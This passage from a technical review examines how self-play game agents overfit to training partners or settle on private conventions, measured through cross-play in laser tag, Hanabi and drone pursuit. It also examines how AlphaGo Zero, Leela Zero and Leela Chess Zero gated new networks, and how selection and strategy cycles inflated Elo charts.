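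One way to search for such a strategy is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. Li and colleagues did this in xiangqi, training the opponents with the AlphaZero algorithm. The opponents won 25.53 per cent of their games against a standard AlphaZero-style program and 8.41 per cent against JiangJun, the team's own program, which trains against a pool of opponents. Li and colleagues conclude that JiangJun is closer to optimal play.

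A true best response would score at least 50 per cent, counting draws as half, because it could copy the agent it faces. Unless most of the games were draws, both trained opponents scored well below this. The lower figure may therefore mean only that JiangJun is harder to learn to beat, and a stronger opponent might still find a strategy that beats it.

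## What happens when independently trained agents meet?

Matches between agents from separate training runs are called *cross-play*. Agents often do worse in cross-play than with the agents they trained with, even if both runs used the same program and settings.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this effect called *joint-policy correlation* (JPC). They ran the same training experiment several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a run's random choices. Each run trained two networks, one for each player, and each network treated the other as part of its environment. After training, every player 1 network played 100 episodes with every player 2 network.

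The results form a matrix with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Each entry is the two players' combined score, averaged over the episodes. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. If *D* is the average of the diagonal entries and *O* is the average of all the others, the proportional loss is

(*D* − *O*)/*D*

Every network counts equally towards both averages, so weaker networks in the cross-run matches can't explain the loss. It comes only from changing partners.

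The largest losses were in laser tag, a two-player game on a small grid with walls. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, ten to each side and two behind, and can fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting the other player twice earns a point and sends that player back to a starting position. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. On the smallest map, pairs from the same run scored 30.44 and pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent.

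| Game | Same run (*D*) | Different runs (*O*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The published figure is 62.5 per cent, although the averages beside it give 60.7. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the loss is greater on larger maps, where the players see a smaller part of the map. In gathering, the players collect apples and can't tag each other. In pathfinding, each player walks to its own goal, and both earn a point once both have arrived. There was almost no loss in these two games, and Lanctot and colleagues presume this is because neither game requires coordination.

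### What the lost points mean

The laser-tag scores add up both players' points, and a tagged player loses none, so the total only counts successful tags. The result therefore doesn't show that agents lose to unfamiliar opponents. A player who outclassed an unfamiliar opponent would score more tags and raise the total.

On the largest map, a player in a same-run pair averaged about 10 points. In cross-run pairs, the two players averaged 5.71 points combined, so even the better one scored less than a player normally did with its own partner. The same was true on the middle map. Both players did worse in cross-run pairs because some of what they could do depended on the partner they had trained with.

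One possible explanation is that training partners learn where to find each other. A tagged player reappears at one of a few starting positions and loses no points, so neither player has much reason to hide. Two networks that train together could settle into a routine of meeting and tagging each other. An unfamiliar opponent that takes different routes would break the routine, especially on a large map where the players often can't see each other.

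An average loss also hides which runs are compatible. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore compares agents pair by pair. If *J*(*i*, *j*) is the score when the first player comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*, their similarity is

*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*J*(*i*, *j*) + *J*(*j*, *i*)) / (*J*(*i*, *i*) + *J*(*j*, *j*))

One minus this number is the proportional loss for a single pair of runs. Suppose six runs fall into two groups of three, and agents score 20 with their own group and 0 with the other. Each run has two compatible partners among the other five, so *O* is 8 and the loss is 60 per cent. The loss would also be 60 per cent if every cross-run pair scored 8, so the pairwise scores are needed to tell whether the runs form two compatible groups or all coordinate poorly with each other.

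### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents from different training runs can fail completely when they play together because they have learned different meanings for hints. Players see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in number order to build five stacks, one for each colour. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. Hints are scarce, so strong teams give them extra meanings.

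*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired ten of its best independently trained agents. Each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other partner. One agent used colour hints to mean that its teammate could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. These very low scores are partly due to the scoring rule, which gave a team zero if it lost all its lives.

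Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let such teams keep their points and still found an 89 per cent drop in the average score. They trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

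Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 when paired. The best choice with a stranger is the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play avoids it because it is worth less.

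Their remedy is to relabel the game at random during training, differently for each player. In Hanabi, this shuffles the names of the colours, so a code that depends on a particular colour no longer works. Relabelling raised the average cross-run score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether each card is playable raised it further to 22.07, 8 per cent below the 24.06 that agents scored when playing with themselves.

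*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives more direct evidence that conventions cause the drop. In three-player Hanabi, its basic agent, which uses no conventions, averaged 20.52 with copies of itself and 20.41 with agents from other runs. Agents trained by the relabelling method scored 23.98 and 17.36. The agent without conventions scored about 3.5 points lower than these with copies of itself, but its score barely fell with agents from other runs.

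### Different conventions or overfitting?

An agent isn't necessarily playing badly when its partner uses a different convention. If a red hint means "play" in one run and "discard" in another, no fixed response to it is right for both partners, so the agent would have to infer from earlier moves which convention its partner was using. The Hanabi results therefore mainly show that the runs settled on different conventions.

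Overfitting is a better description when the agent could see what to do but never learned to do it because its training partners never required it. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports a clear case in a cooperative task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. Every agent could see the positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

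They trained with MADDPG, an algorithm that Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations, but during training MADDPG evaluates those actions using the observations and actions of all the agents.

In one run, the agents came to favour particular landmarks. When they covered all three landmarks, agent 3 took the third one 99 per cent of the time and agent 1 took it 1 per cent. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent with two programs that always went straight to fixed landmarks. With only the third landmark free, agent 3 completed the task in 78 per cent of episodes, compared with 48 per cent for the original team and 3 per cent for agent 1.

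Agent 1 needed no code to solve this problem, since two landmarks had visitors and one didn't. But its usual partners had always covered the third landmark. Shuffling the order in which the agents appeared in one another's observations made them about as successful with the fixed programs as with their own partners. This suggests that the original agents had relied on knowing which partner was which.

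Separate training runs sometimes develop compatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five runs and found that cross-play results closely matched self-play results. In Hanabi, agents trained with Rainbow, a different learning algorithm, converged on similar strategies in every run. *The Hanabi Challenge* suggests that this may be partly because they remembered only the last action, which left fewer possible codes. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) compared five training runs of a card-playing agent. The agents agreed on common conventions and differed greatly only in situations that each made up less than 1 per cent of plays.

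An agent that plays well with agents trained from other seeds may still play badly with other unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two agents. The ordinary self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but 9.15 with people. Their relabelling agent averaged 15.75 with people. The ordinary runs probably shared habits that people didn't, and testing those runs with each other couldn't reveal them.

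Pairing agents trained by different versions of a program may not be a much harder test than pairing agents trained by the same version with different seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) trained 176 agents for the cooperative game Yokai, using 22 versions of the training program. It discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the other 11, agents coordinated as well with agents from a different version as with those from another run of their own version. This supports testing with different seeds, which takes less work, at least for the details that the experiment varied. The result may not extend to human partners, who differ from a trained agent in more ways than an agent from another version does.

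### Training against a mixture of policies

Lanctot and colleagues tried to reduce the laser-tag losses by giving each agent a wider range of partners. Their general method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), one of the schemes that Hernandez and colleagues later compared. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a pool containing one policy that moves at random.
2. Play every combination of policies from the pools and record the average scores in a table.
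3. Use the table to assign a probability to each policy in each pool.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, add it to the player's pool and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. Giving the newest policy a probability of 1 makes each new policy a best response to the last one, so training cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Giving every policy the same probability produces fictitious self-play. Hernandez and colleagues used the Nash equilibrium of the table. Lanctot and colleagues warn that an agent trained only against an equilibrium can be unprepared for situations that never arise in it, so they give every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

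PSRO can be slow because each new policy may have to learn the basics again. *Deep cognitive hierarchies* (DCH) is a faster approximation that fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 moves at random. Each higher level trains against a changing mixture of policies from its own level and those below it. With two players and ten levels, 20 training processes regularly exchange copies of their policies. These copies are always slightly out of date, which makes DCH less exact than PSRO. But DCH doesn't have to store a table of every combination of policies, which would have 10,000 entries for four players with ten policies each.

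With ten levels, DCH greatly reduced the loss on all three laser-tag maps.

| Laser-tag map | Same run | Different runs | Loss with DCH | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | 34.2% |
| Middle | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Largest | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | 71.7% |

The published loss for the middle map again differs from the 13.1 per cent calculated from its averages, but either figure is a large improvement. Little of the improvement comes from same-run pairs getting worse, which can also shrink a proportional loss. On the largest map, the same-run score fell by only 1.4 points, while the cross-run score rose from 5.71 to 15.90.

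Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels and 15.6 per cent with five, almost the same as with ten. These agents drew a policy from their whole mixture. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the top-level policy, the losses were 14.7, 27 and 11.8 per cent from the smallest map to the largest. Keeping the mixture therefore helped on the two smaller maps but not on the largest.

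DCH could have reduced the loss in two ways. Training with many policies may have made agents better at playing with unfamiliar agents, or the runs may have become more alike because every run builds its hierarchy on the same random player. Pairing DCH agents with ordinary agents from other runs would help separate these explanations, because the ordinary agents would still behave in ways specific to their own runs.

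Hu and colleagues tried cognitive hierarchies and population training in Hanabi, and neither produced high cross-play scores. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because both methods would fail in the lever game. For an agent that trains with a random partner, nine levers are equally good, so it has to pick one arbitrarily. DCH's success in laser tag suggests that the habits there were less arbitrary than a choice among identical levers. Overfitting is therefore a plausible part of the laser-tag loss, but we can't tell from the published matrices how large a part.

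An agent can do well against a wider range of players and still be easier to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues also tested their methods, PSRO and DCH, in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Both methods won more against a set of fixed opponents than a neural-network version of fictitious self-play did, but the fictitious self-play agent ended up less exploitable.

### What to compare in a zero-sum game

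The JPC formula doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because the agents' combined score is the same whoever plays. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, every entry in the matrix is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, every entry is 1 and the formula gives zero, however badly the agents overfit.

Lanctot and colleagues describe a general version that keeps a separate table for each player. In a two-player game with different roles, this means comparing win rates by role. Suppose two runs each train a penalty taker and a goalkeeper, and the takers score at these rates.

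| | Keeper from run 1 | Keeper from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Taker from run 1** | 50% | 70% |
| **Taker from run 2** | 70% | 50% |

Each keeper saves half the penalties from the taker in its own training run but only 30 per cent from the taker in the other run. Each keeper has apparently learned the habits of the taker it trained with.

However, the comparison shows only the net effect of adaptation on both sides. If the takers had also learned their own keepers' weaknesses, and this had raised their score against those keepers by 20 points, they would score 70 per cent against every keeper. The table would then show no sign of adaptation by either side.

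In a symmetric game where one network plays both sides, the average score between independently trained networks can't show whether they have overfitted to their training opponents. One network's wins are the other's losses, so the average is always 50 per cent, the same as each network scores against itself. Individual pairings can still be informative, but a network may lose one because it is weaker in general rather than because it has overfitted.

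A better test varies how the agent trained and keeps the test opponents fixed, drawing them from training runs that neither agent being compared took part in. If an agent trained with one opponent loses to the test opponents, but an agent of the same design trained with several opponents beats them, then the game didn't make the first agent's loss unavoidable.

### Evidence from competitive games

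*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) has the closest competitive counterpart to the laser-tag matrices. It trained an agent on a task while an adversary learned to lower the agent's reward, then swapped adversaries between runs with different seeds. Agents trained with a single adversary scored highly against it but very badly against the adversary from any other run. Agents trained with three adversaries generally held up against those from other runs.

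This is much stronger evidence of overfitting than the laser-tag result. The score measures only the agent's performance, so a drop means that the adversary did better, and an agent doesn't need to share a convention with an adversary trained to make it fail. The comparison between one adversary and three is less conclusive, because each group of agents faced adversaries from its own kind of run, and adversaries trained in threes may each be weaker. Testing the agents trained against three adversaries on those from the single-adversary runs would rule that out.

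Lowe and colleagues had already warned that agents in competitive games can become strong by overfitting to their competitors' behaviour, and may then fail when the competitors change. To counter this, they trained an *ensemble* of two or three policies for each player. At the start of each episode, the program picks one policy at random for each side, so every policy meets several opponents.

They compared ensembles with single policies in three games. In keep-away, an adversary tries to push an agent away from a goal and occupy the goal itself. In physical deception, two agents try to reach a goal without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks is the goal. In predator-prey, four slow predators chase one fast prey, and the prey counts as the adversary. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials. Higher numbers are better for the adversary in the first two games, and lower numbers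 are better for the prey in the third.

| Measure | Both single | Only adversary has ensemble | Only agents have ensemble | Both have ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames the adversary holds the goal | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames the adversary is at the goal | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: collisions with the prey | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

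Switching either side from a single policy to an ensemble helped that side against both kinds of opponent in every game, but the benefit varied greatly. Against single-policy agents, an ensemble let the adversary spend 31 per cent more time at the goal in physical deception and reduced collisions with the prey by 38 per cent, but the gain in keep-away was only 5 per cent. Giving the agents an ensemble against a single-policy adversary improved their results by 5 per cent or less in all three games.

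These results are consistent with overfitting, but they don't rule out other explanations. Lowe and colleagues compared two training methods but didn't report how a single policy's score changed when its training opponent was replaced with one from another run. Ensembles could have done better for other reasons, such as exploring more strategies during training. Ensembles also don't always make agents more adaptable. When Matiisen and colleagues tried them in the landmark task, the agents did better with their trained partners but still failed with the fixed programs.

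In one test on Singh's tile-painting game, results against the training partner were misleading. Singh had stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. By game 8,400 the network was winning 97 to 100 per cent of its recent games against its partner, but after 12,000 games it won only 12.6 per cent against a player that moved at random. Singh attributes this to overfitting, though the partner may also have been very weak, and this was a single run.

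In the ten runs where random players replaced the partner in a fifth of the games, the win rate against the partner and the win rate against the random player had a correlation of 0.47, so the first accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the second.

More recent tables mostly compare training methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) played all pairs of runs from different methods against each other, with ten seeds per method in a laser-tag game and five in car racing. The agents played on human-designed levels and tracks that they had not seen in training. MAESTRO, a method that selects difficult combinations of opponent and environment, had the best average results across all opponents. This is good evidence about which method does best against unfamiliar opponents, but it doesn't measure how much worse an agent does against them than against its own training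 partner, because the averages combine overfitting with differences in general strength.

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) give results by role for three simulated drones that try to catch a fourth. They trained both sides in several ways and ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing. Some agents trained only against a scripted opponent, and some only against the latest version of a learning opponent. Others played half their games against the latest version and half against a pool of older ones, facing the hardest of these most often. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader.

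| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against a script | Evader trained against latest pursuers | Evader trained with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest evader and a pool | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Gavin and Bronz conclude that the pursuers in the first row overfitted to the scripted evader, because their catch rate collapsed against evaders that had learned. But both other groups of pursuers caught the scripted evader more often, although neither had trained against it. An overfitted agent should excel against the opponent it trained with, so much of the collapse may be because these pursuers were weaker overall.

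The evader that trained against a scripted pursuer is a better example. It escaped that pursuer for the full ten seconds in 93.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 88.2 per cent for the evaders in the next column. Against the pursuers in the second row, it escaped in only 22.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 25.4 per cent for the evader that trained against the latest pursuers. It did slightly better against its own training opponent and slightly worse against a learned one, as expected from overfitting, but the differences are small and could vary between training runs.

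The second row shows little sign that pursuers overfit to the latest evader. They caught the evader trained by the same method 50.9 per cent of the time and did better against both evaders to its left. Their rate fell to 22.5 per cent against the evader trained with a pool, but that evader was harder to catch for every group except the pursuers trained the same way. Gavin and Bronz suggest that having three pursuers against one evader reduces overfitting by leaving the evader fewer escape routes. Testing this would require running each method several times, so that pursuers could meet evaders of the same kind that they hadn't trained with.

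## Should a new network have to beat the old one before it is used?

AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it won a test match, or *gate*, against the best network so far. AlphaZero, its successor, dropped the match and always used the latest network. Open-source programs have used both approaches and several compromises.

AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the current best network. If it won more than 55 per cent, it became the best network and generated the self-play games from then on. Silver and colleagues used this test to keep the quality of the training games high, and they set the threshold above 50 per cent "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

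When a candidate failed, training continued from the candidate's weights, not the old ones, and the next checkpoint played its own match 1,000 steps later. The gate therefore controls which network plays the training games, but it doesn't undo anything the network in training has learned or forgotten.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays with its latest weights. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so a Go program can become strong without a gate. But the match doesn't show whether removing the gate helped, because the two programs differed in other ways too. For example, only AlphaGo Zero added rotated and reflected positions to its training data.

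### How often luck decides the match

A candidate that is exactly as strong as the current best wins 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It reaches 220 wins about 2.6 per cent of the time, and 221 about 2 per cent. The risk is small for one candidate, but a training run has many, and after 27 equally strong candidates the chance that at least one has reached 220 wins by luck is about 50 per cent.

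AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 700,000 training steps, which produced about 700 candidates. If every candidate had been only as strong as the current best, about 18 would still have reached the 220 wins needed for promotion. Most were presumably improvements, but false promotions become more common late in a run, when progress slows and candidates differ little from the current best.

Promoting a network that is only as strong as the old one does little harm to training, but it distorts the record of progress, because a score of 55 per cent counts as a gain of 35 Elo. Eighteen such promotions would add more than 600 Elo to a chart without any improvement in play.

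A gate also rejects some networks that are better than the old one. The table shows how often candidates of different strengths would pass a gate of 220 wins in 400 games and KataGo's gate of 100 wins in 200.

| Candidate's true score | Elo difference | Wins at least 220 of 400 | Wins at least 100 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 48% | −14 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.6% | 53% |
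| 52% | +14 | 12% | 74% |
| 55% | +35 | 52% | 93% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | 99.8% |

The stricter gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it rejects nearly half of the candidates that are 35 Elo stronger. KataGo's gate accepts most of the stronger candidates, but also almost a third of those that are 14 Elo weaker.

### Stopping a match early

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that volunteers trained on their own computers, kept AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent gate but could end a match before 400 games. It used a *sequential probability ratio test*, which checks after each game whether the results are enough to decide the match. Calignano and Pihlajisto set out the calculation in *SPRT.cpp*, a file in the program's source code.

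The test compares two hypotheses about the candidate's true score, *p*₀ and *p*₁. In a game without draws, the running total after *W* wins and *L* losses is

*W* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + *L* ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

If the hypotheses are true scores of 50 and 55 per cent, each win adds 0.095 to the total and each loss subtracts 0.105. The candidate passes if the total rises above ln((1 − β)/α) and fails if it drops below ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the accepted risk of passing a candidate whose true score is 50 per cent and β the accepted risk of failing one whose true score is 55 per cent. If both risks are 5 per cent, the bounds are 2.944 and −2.944.

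The test rejects a poor candidate quickly, after about 120 games on average if its true score is 40 per cent. A candidate as strong as the old network would need more than 500, so it makes sense to stop at 400 and apply the 55 per cent rule if the test hasn't reached a decision.

*LZ's progression* (2019), part of a Go forum thread, quotes several official match records. The table adds the running total for each match, assuming hypotheses of 50 and 55 per cent.

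| Match | Wins and losses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Network 99a8d3a3, one match | 226–174 | 3.21 |
| Network 99a8d3a3, another match | 115–132 | −2.95 |
| Network 239 against network 230 | 212–188 | 0.40 |
| Network 240 against network 230 | 225–176 | 2.90 |

The 115–132 match fits these settings closely, since its last loss took the total just past the lower bound. Network 239 reached neither bound and failed with 53 per cent after 400 games. Network 240 ended just short of the upper bound and passed with 56 per cent. A Discord user replayed that match, and network 240 did slightly better, winning 233 of 400 games.

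The two results for network 99a8d3a3 are harder to reconcile. If both matches were against the same opponent, chance would produce a gap that wide in only about one in 70 pairs of matches. A forum member picked out this case because it looked odd, so it is weaker evidence that something was wrong. It still shows how much the decision to accept a network can depend on one match.

In another example, a server error in August 2019 let a match run far beyond 400 games. The records show the candidate passing after 708 games, with 55.1 per cent, and failing after 923, with 54 per cent.

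### Why promotions overstate progress

Leela Zero numbered its networks in order of promotion, so network 239 came nine promotions after network 230. If each new network had a true score of 55 per cent against its predecessor, and Elo's assumptions held, network 239 should have scored about 86 per cent against network 230, but it scored 53 per cent.

An earlier part of the thread, *LZ's progression* (2018), has a similar case from a period of faster improvement. Forum member Vargo multiplied the odds from 11 successive promotions and calculated that the newest network should win 93 per cent of its games against the oldest. In a 100-game match, it won 78. That is a gain of about 220 Elo instead of the predicted 456, and luck cannot explain so large a gap over 100 games.

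Selection explains at least part of the gap. A candidate is more likely to pass if it has been lucky, so the scores of promoted networks are too high on average. Another forum member gave the extreme example of a bug that makes the program play random moves no matter which network it loads. Some candidates would still pass by luck, and the chart would keep climbing. The networks may also have been learning to beat their immediate predecessors, a skill that would only partly carry over to older opponents.

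Ratings can mislead in the same way without a gate. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) trained a Go program in AlphaZero's style and rated each saved network by comparing it with the one before. The ratings rose fairly steadily, and they rose further when the team compared networks saved at shorter intervals. Rating the same networks on their results against an equilibrium mixture of all of them revealed a clear drop in skill between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, which the earlier ratings did not show.

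### Leela Chess Zero loosens its gate

Leela Chess Zero, a related project, almost abandoned its gate in spring 2018. The gate had required a new network to score more than 55 per cent against the current one. On 29 March, Linscott (2018) told volunteers in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* that the project would accept networks up to 50 Elo weaker than the current one, which corresponds to a score of about 43 per cent.

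A network that had measured 18 Elo weaker than its predecessor passed almost at once, and a volunteer asked why the project would use it. Another contributor, jkiliani, replied that the difference was within the noise, which is reasonable because even 600 games without draws leave a standard error of about 14 Elo. Jkiliani also argued that a network should play newly learned moves as soon as possible, because the results then correct its mistakes sooner and help it escape *local optima*, where every small change makes the network worse although a much better one exists further away.

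The 50 Elo limit was meant to stop faulty networks. Leela Zero sampled its network at several points in each round of training, and its gate rejected any that had overfitted to their training data. Leela Chess Zero produced only one network per round, and jkiliani suspected that at least one recent network had overfitted.

The project's progress chart soon seemed to turn downwards. By 1 April, three accepted networks had lost 46, 28 and 18 Elo, a total of 92, which was more than the limit for a single network. A few days later, network 92 stood at 4,564 Elo on the chart, 130 below network 83. A volunteer named Lyudmil Antonov pointed to three long dips and suggested that the new rule was a cause, though he acknowledged that progress had slowed before the rule came in.

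Direct matches gave conflicting results. Network 92 beat network 83 by 20 Elo, despite being rated lower. Another volunteer then played network 94 against network 83 from a set of prepared openings, and network 94 came out about 40 Elo weaker after 64 games. A 64-game match without draws has a standard error of about 43 Elo, so that result could easily be chance. The 20 Elo advantage isn't clear evidence either if that match had about 600 games, like others at the time.

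Michel Van den Bergh objected to drawing any conclusion from the chart. The project used the same matches to choose networks and to measure progress, which biases the measurement. A more serious problem was that each match repeated only a few openings, so it measured how much better a network had become at those openings. Since the openings the networks played most changed over time, the gains couldn't be added up to give a rating.

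The change of rule could also have flattened the chart by itself. Suppose all the networks were equally strong. Under the old gate, the chart could only rise, because only scores above 55 per cent counted. Under the new rule, it would stay nearly level, because most small losses counted too. We would therefore expect the chart to rise more slowly after 29 March even if the networks were improving as fast as before.

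On 7 April, after a network measured more than 100 Elo weaker than its predecessor, Linscott changed the limit to 150 Elo. He explained that the matches weren't representative because most used a single opening, and that the project was working on adding variety. The episode doesn't show whether the looser gate helped or harmed training.

### A cycle that passes every test

A longer match reduces the effect of luck, but it can't stop a strategy cycle, because each network in the cycle really does beat the one it replaces. A member of the Go forum gave an example with three networks. Network A beats B because A is good at ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and B is bad at them. B beats C because B is good at races between groups that are trying to capture each other, and C is bad at those. C beats A because it judges positions best.

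Suppose each network scores 60 per cent against the one it beats, and training produces them in the order C, B, A and then C again.

| Promotion | Match | Score | Rating on the chart | True score against the original C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | B beats C | 60% | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | A beats B | 60% | 141 | 40% |
| 3 | C beats A | 60% | 211 | 50% |

Each candidate has a 98 per cent chance of passing the 400-game gate. After three promotions, the program plays as it did at the start, but its Elo rating is 211 points higher. After 30, its rating has risen by more than 2,100 points and it still plays like the original. A 4,000-game match would make every promotion almost certain.

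The developers of Minigo, another open-source Go program, describe a related doubt in *Results*, their log of training runs. A network from run 14 was the first to read ladders consistently, and it beat the networks from run 12, which couldn't. The developers weren't sure whether it was stronger overall or was only exploiting that weakness. They concluded that it was stronger overall because it also did well against outside programs.

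### Testing against several past champions

A gate that includes older champions would stop this three-network cycle. Once B has replaced C, candidate A would have to play both. It would score 60 per cent against B and 40 per cent against C, so it would fail whether the rule applied to each match or to the average.

Training would then stay with B until it produced a network that could beat both. The gate wouldn't help produce one, because all the training games would still come from B playing itself. Learning the missing skill may require games against the old champions.

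Bill Spight, another forum member, suggested that testing against the previous three or four champions would probably be enough, but the number needed depends on the cycle. In the earlier example with seven strategies in a circle, endless cycling is still possible if a new strategy must beat each of the latest two champions, but not if it must beat each of the latest three. Longer or more complicated cycles could require testing against more champions.

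Testing against a larger pool of past champions takes more games and rejects more good networks. If a candidate has to win 220 of 400 games against each of ten champions, the test takes 4,000 games. A candidate with a true score of 60 per cent against every champion would pass all ten matches about 83 per cent of the time, but one with a true score of 55 per cent would pass only about once in 700 attempts.

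Dividing 400 games equally among the ten champions and requiring 55 per cent overall would take no more computation than the ordinary gate. But the average can hide that a candidate has forgotten how to beat one opponent, as it did in the earlier four-checkpoint example. A candidate could score 60 per cent against nine champions and only 10 per cent against the tenth, and still average 55 per cent. A compromise would be to require a good average and a lower minimum score against each opponent.

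### What a gate catches and what it delays

The best argument for a gate is that it stops a broken network from filling the training data with bad games. Minigo had no gate, and a bug in its third run left the network training on what was effectively noise. The developers noticed signs of trouble only after a few days. In a later run, the network improved dramatically after a cut in the learning rate, then lost almost all of the gain. The developers eventually started a new run from an earlier checkpoint. This had much the same effect as a gate, but only after the program had spent time on poor games.

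A short, lenient test can catch a broken network. A network 300 Elo weaker than the current one scores about 15 per cent against it. If a candidate must win at least 15 of 50 games, a network that weak would pass only about once in 200 attempts, while one as strong as the current network would pass more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

A gate can also check something that training doesn't directly reward. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a Go program that trained to maximise its points margin. Its gate counted wins, to check that larger margins also meant a better player. The program played 2,000 self-play games in each cycle and another 400 for the gate, so a sixth of its games were test games.

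Gating took a smaller share of the computation in larger projects. AlphaGo Zero played 280,000 games in its 700 gating matches, about 6 per cent of the number it used for training. KataGo used two of its 28 graphics processors for gating, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. It turned off the random moves and handicaps of its training games during these matches to measure strength more accurately.

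The delay that testing causes is probably a bigger drawback than the test games themselves. AlphaGo Zero produced a candidate about every 7,000 self-play games. If each candidate were 5 Elo stronger than the last, the fifth would typically be the first to pass, so the old network would play about 35,000 games before being replaced. If about 70 candidates failed in a row, every game in the 500,000-game buffer would come from the same network. The candidates would then be learning from increasingly outdated and similar games.

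The argument about local optima is less certain. Leela Chess Zero's volunteers compared training to climbing a hill, where a climber who never steps down gets stuck on a small peak. But under AlphaGo Zero's gate, a failed candidate's weights stay in training, so the network can still get worse before it gets better. The gate only prevents the temporarily weaker network from generating games. That might slow the discovery of a new style, but none of the volunteers had an experiment showing that it does.

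Testing networks before release matters even for programs that always train with the latest version. Tian and colleagues trained without a gate for 1.5 million steps, and the strength of their networks varied widely throughout. They then used matches between the networks to choose a final version from step 1.29 million. Minigo's developers also found large differences between successive networks.

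Tian and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of gated and ungated training. They trained one small network with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and another with AlphaZero's, for 12 hours each, and the AlphaZero-style network won their match 100–0. They had expected AlphaZero's procedure to do better because its parts don't have to wait for one another, so it processes more data in the same time. Because the comparison fixed training time rather than the number of games, it can't separate this speed advantage from the gate's effect on learning.

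The evidence from the other projects is even less direct. KataGo's developer tested several features by removing them in separate runs, but kept the gate in every run. Minigo never used a gate, and Leela Chess Zero changed its gating rule partway through a single run. A fair comparison would give gated and ungated runs the same number of self-play games, repeat each several times, and test the resulting networks against the same outside opponents.

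## What did the StarCraft II and Dota 2 systems record?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five relied on the choice of training opponents, rather than a gate, to prevent forgetting. DeepMind also measured how much AlphaStar's agents forgot under different training schemes. OpenAI warned of forgetting in Dota 2 but published no comparable measurement.

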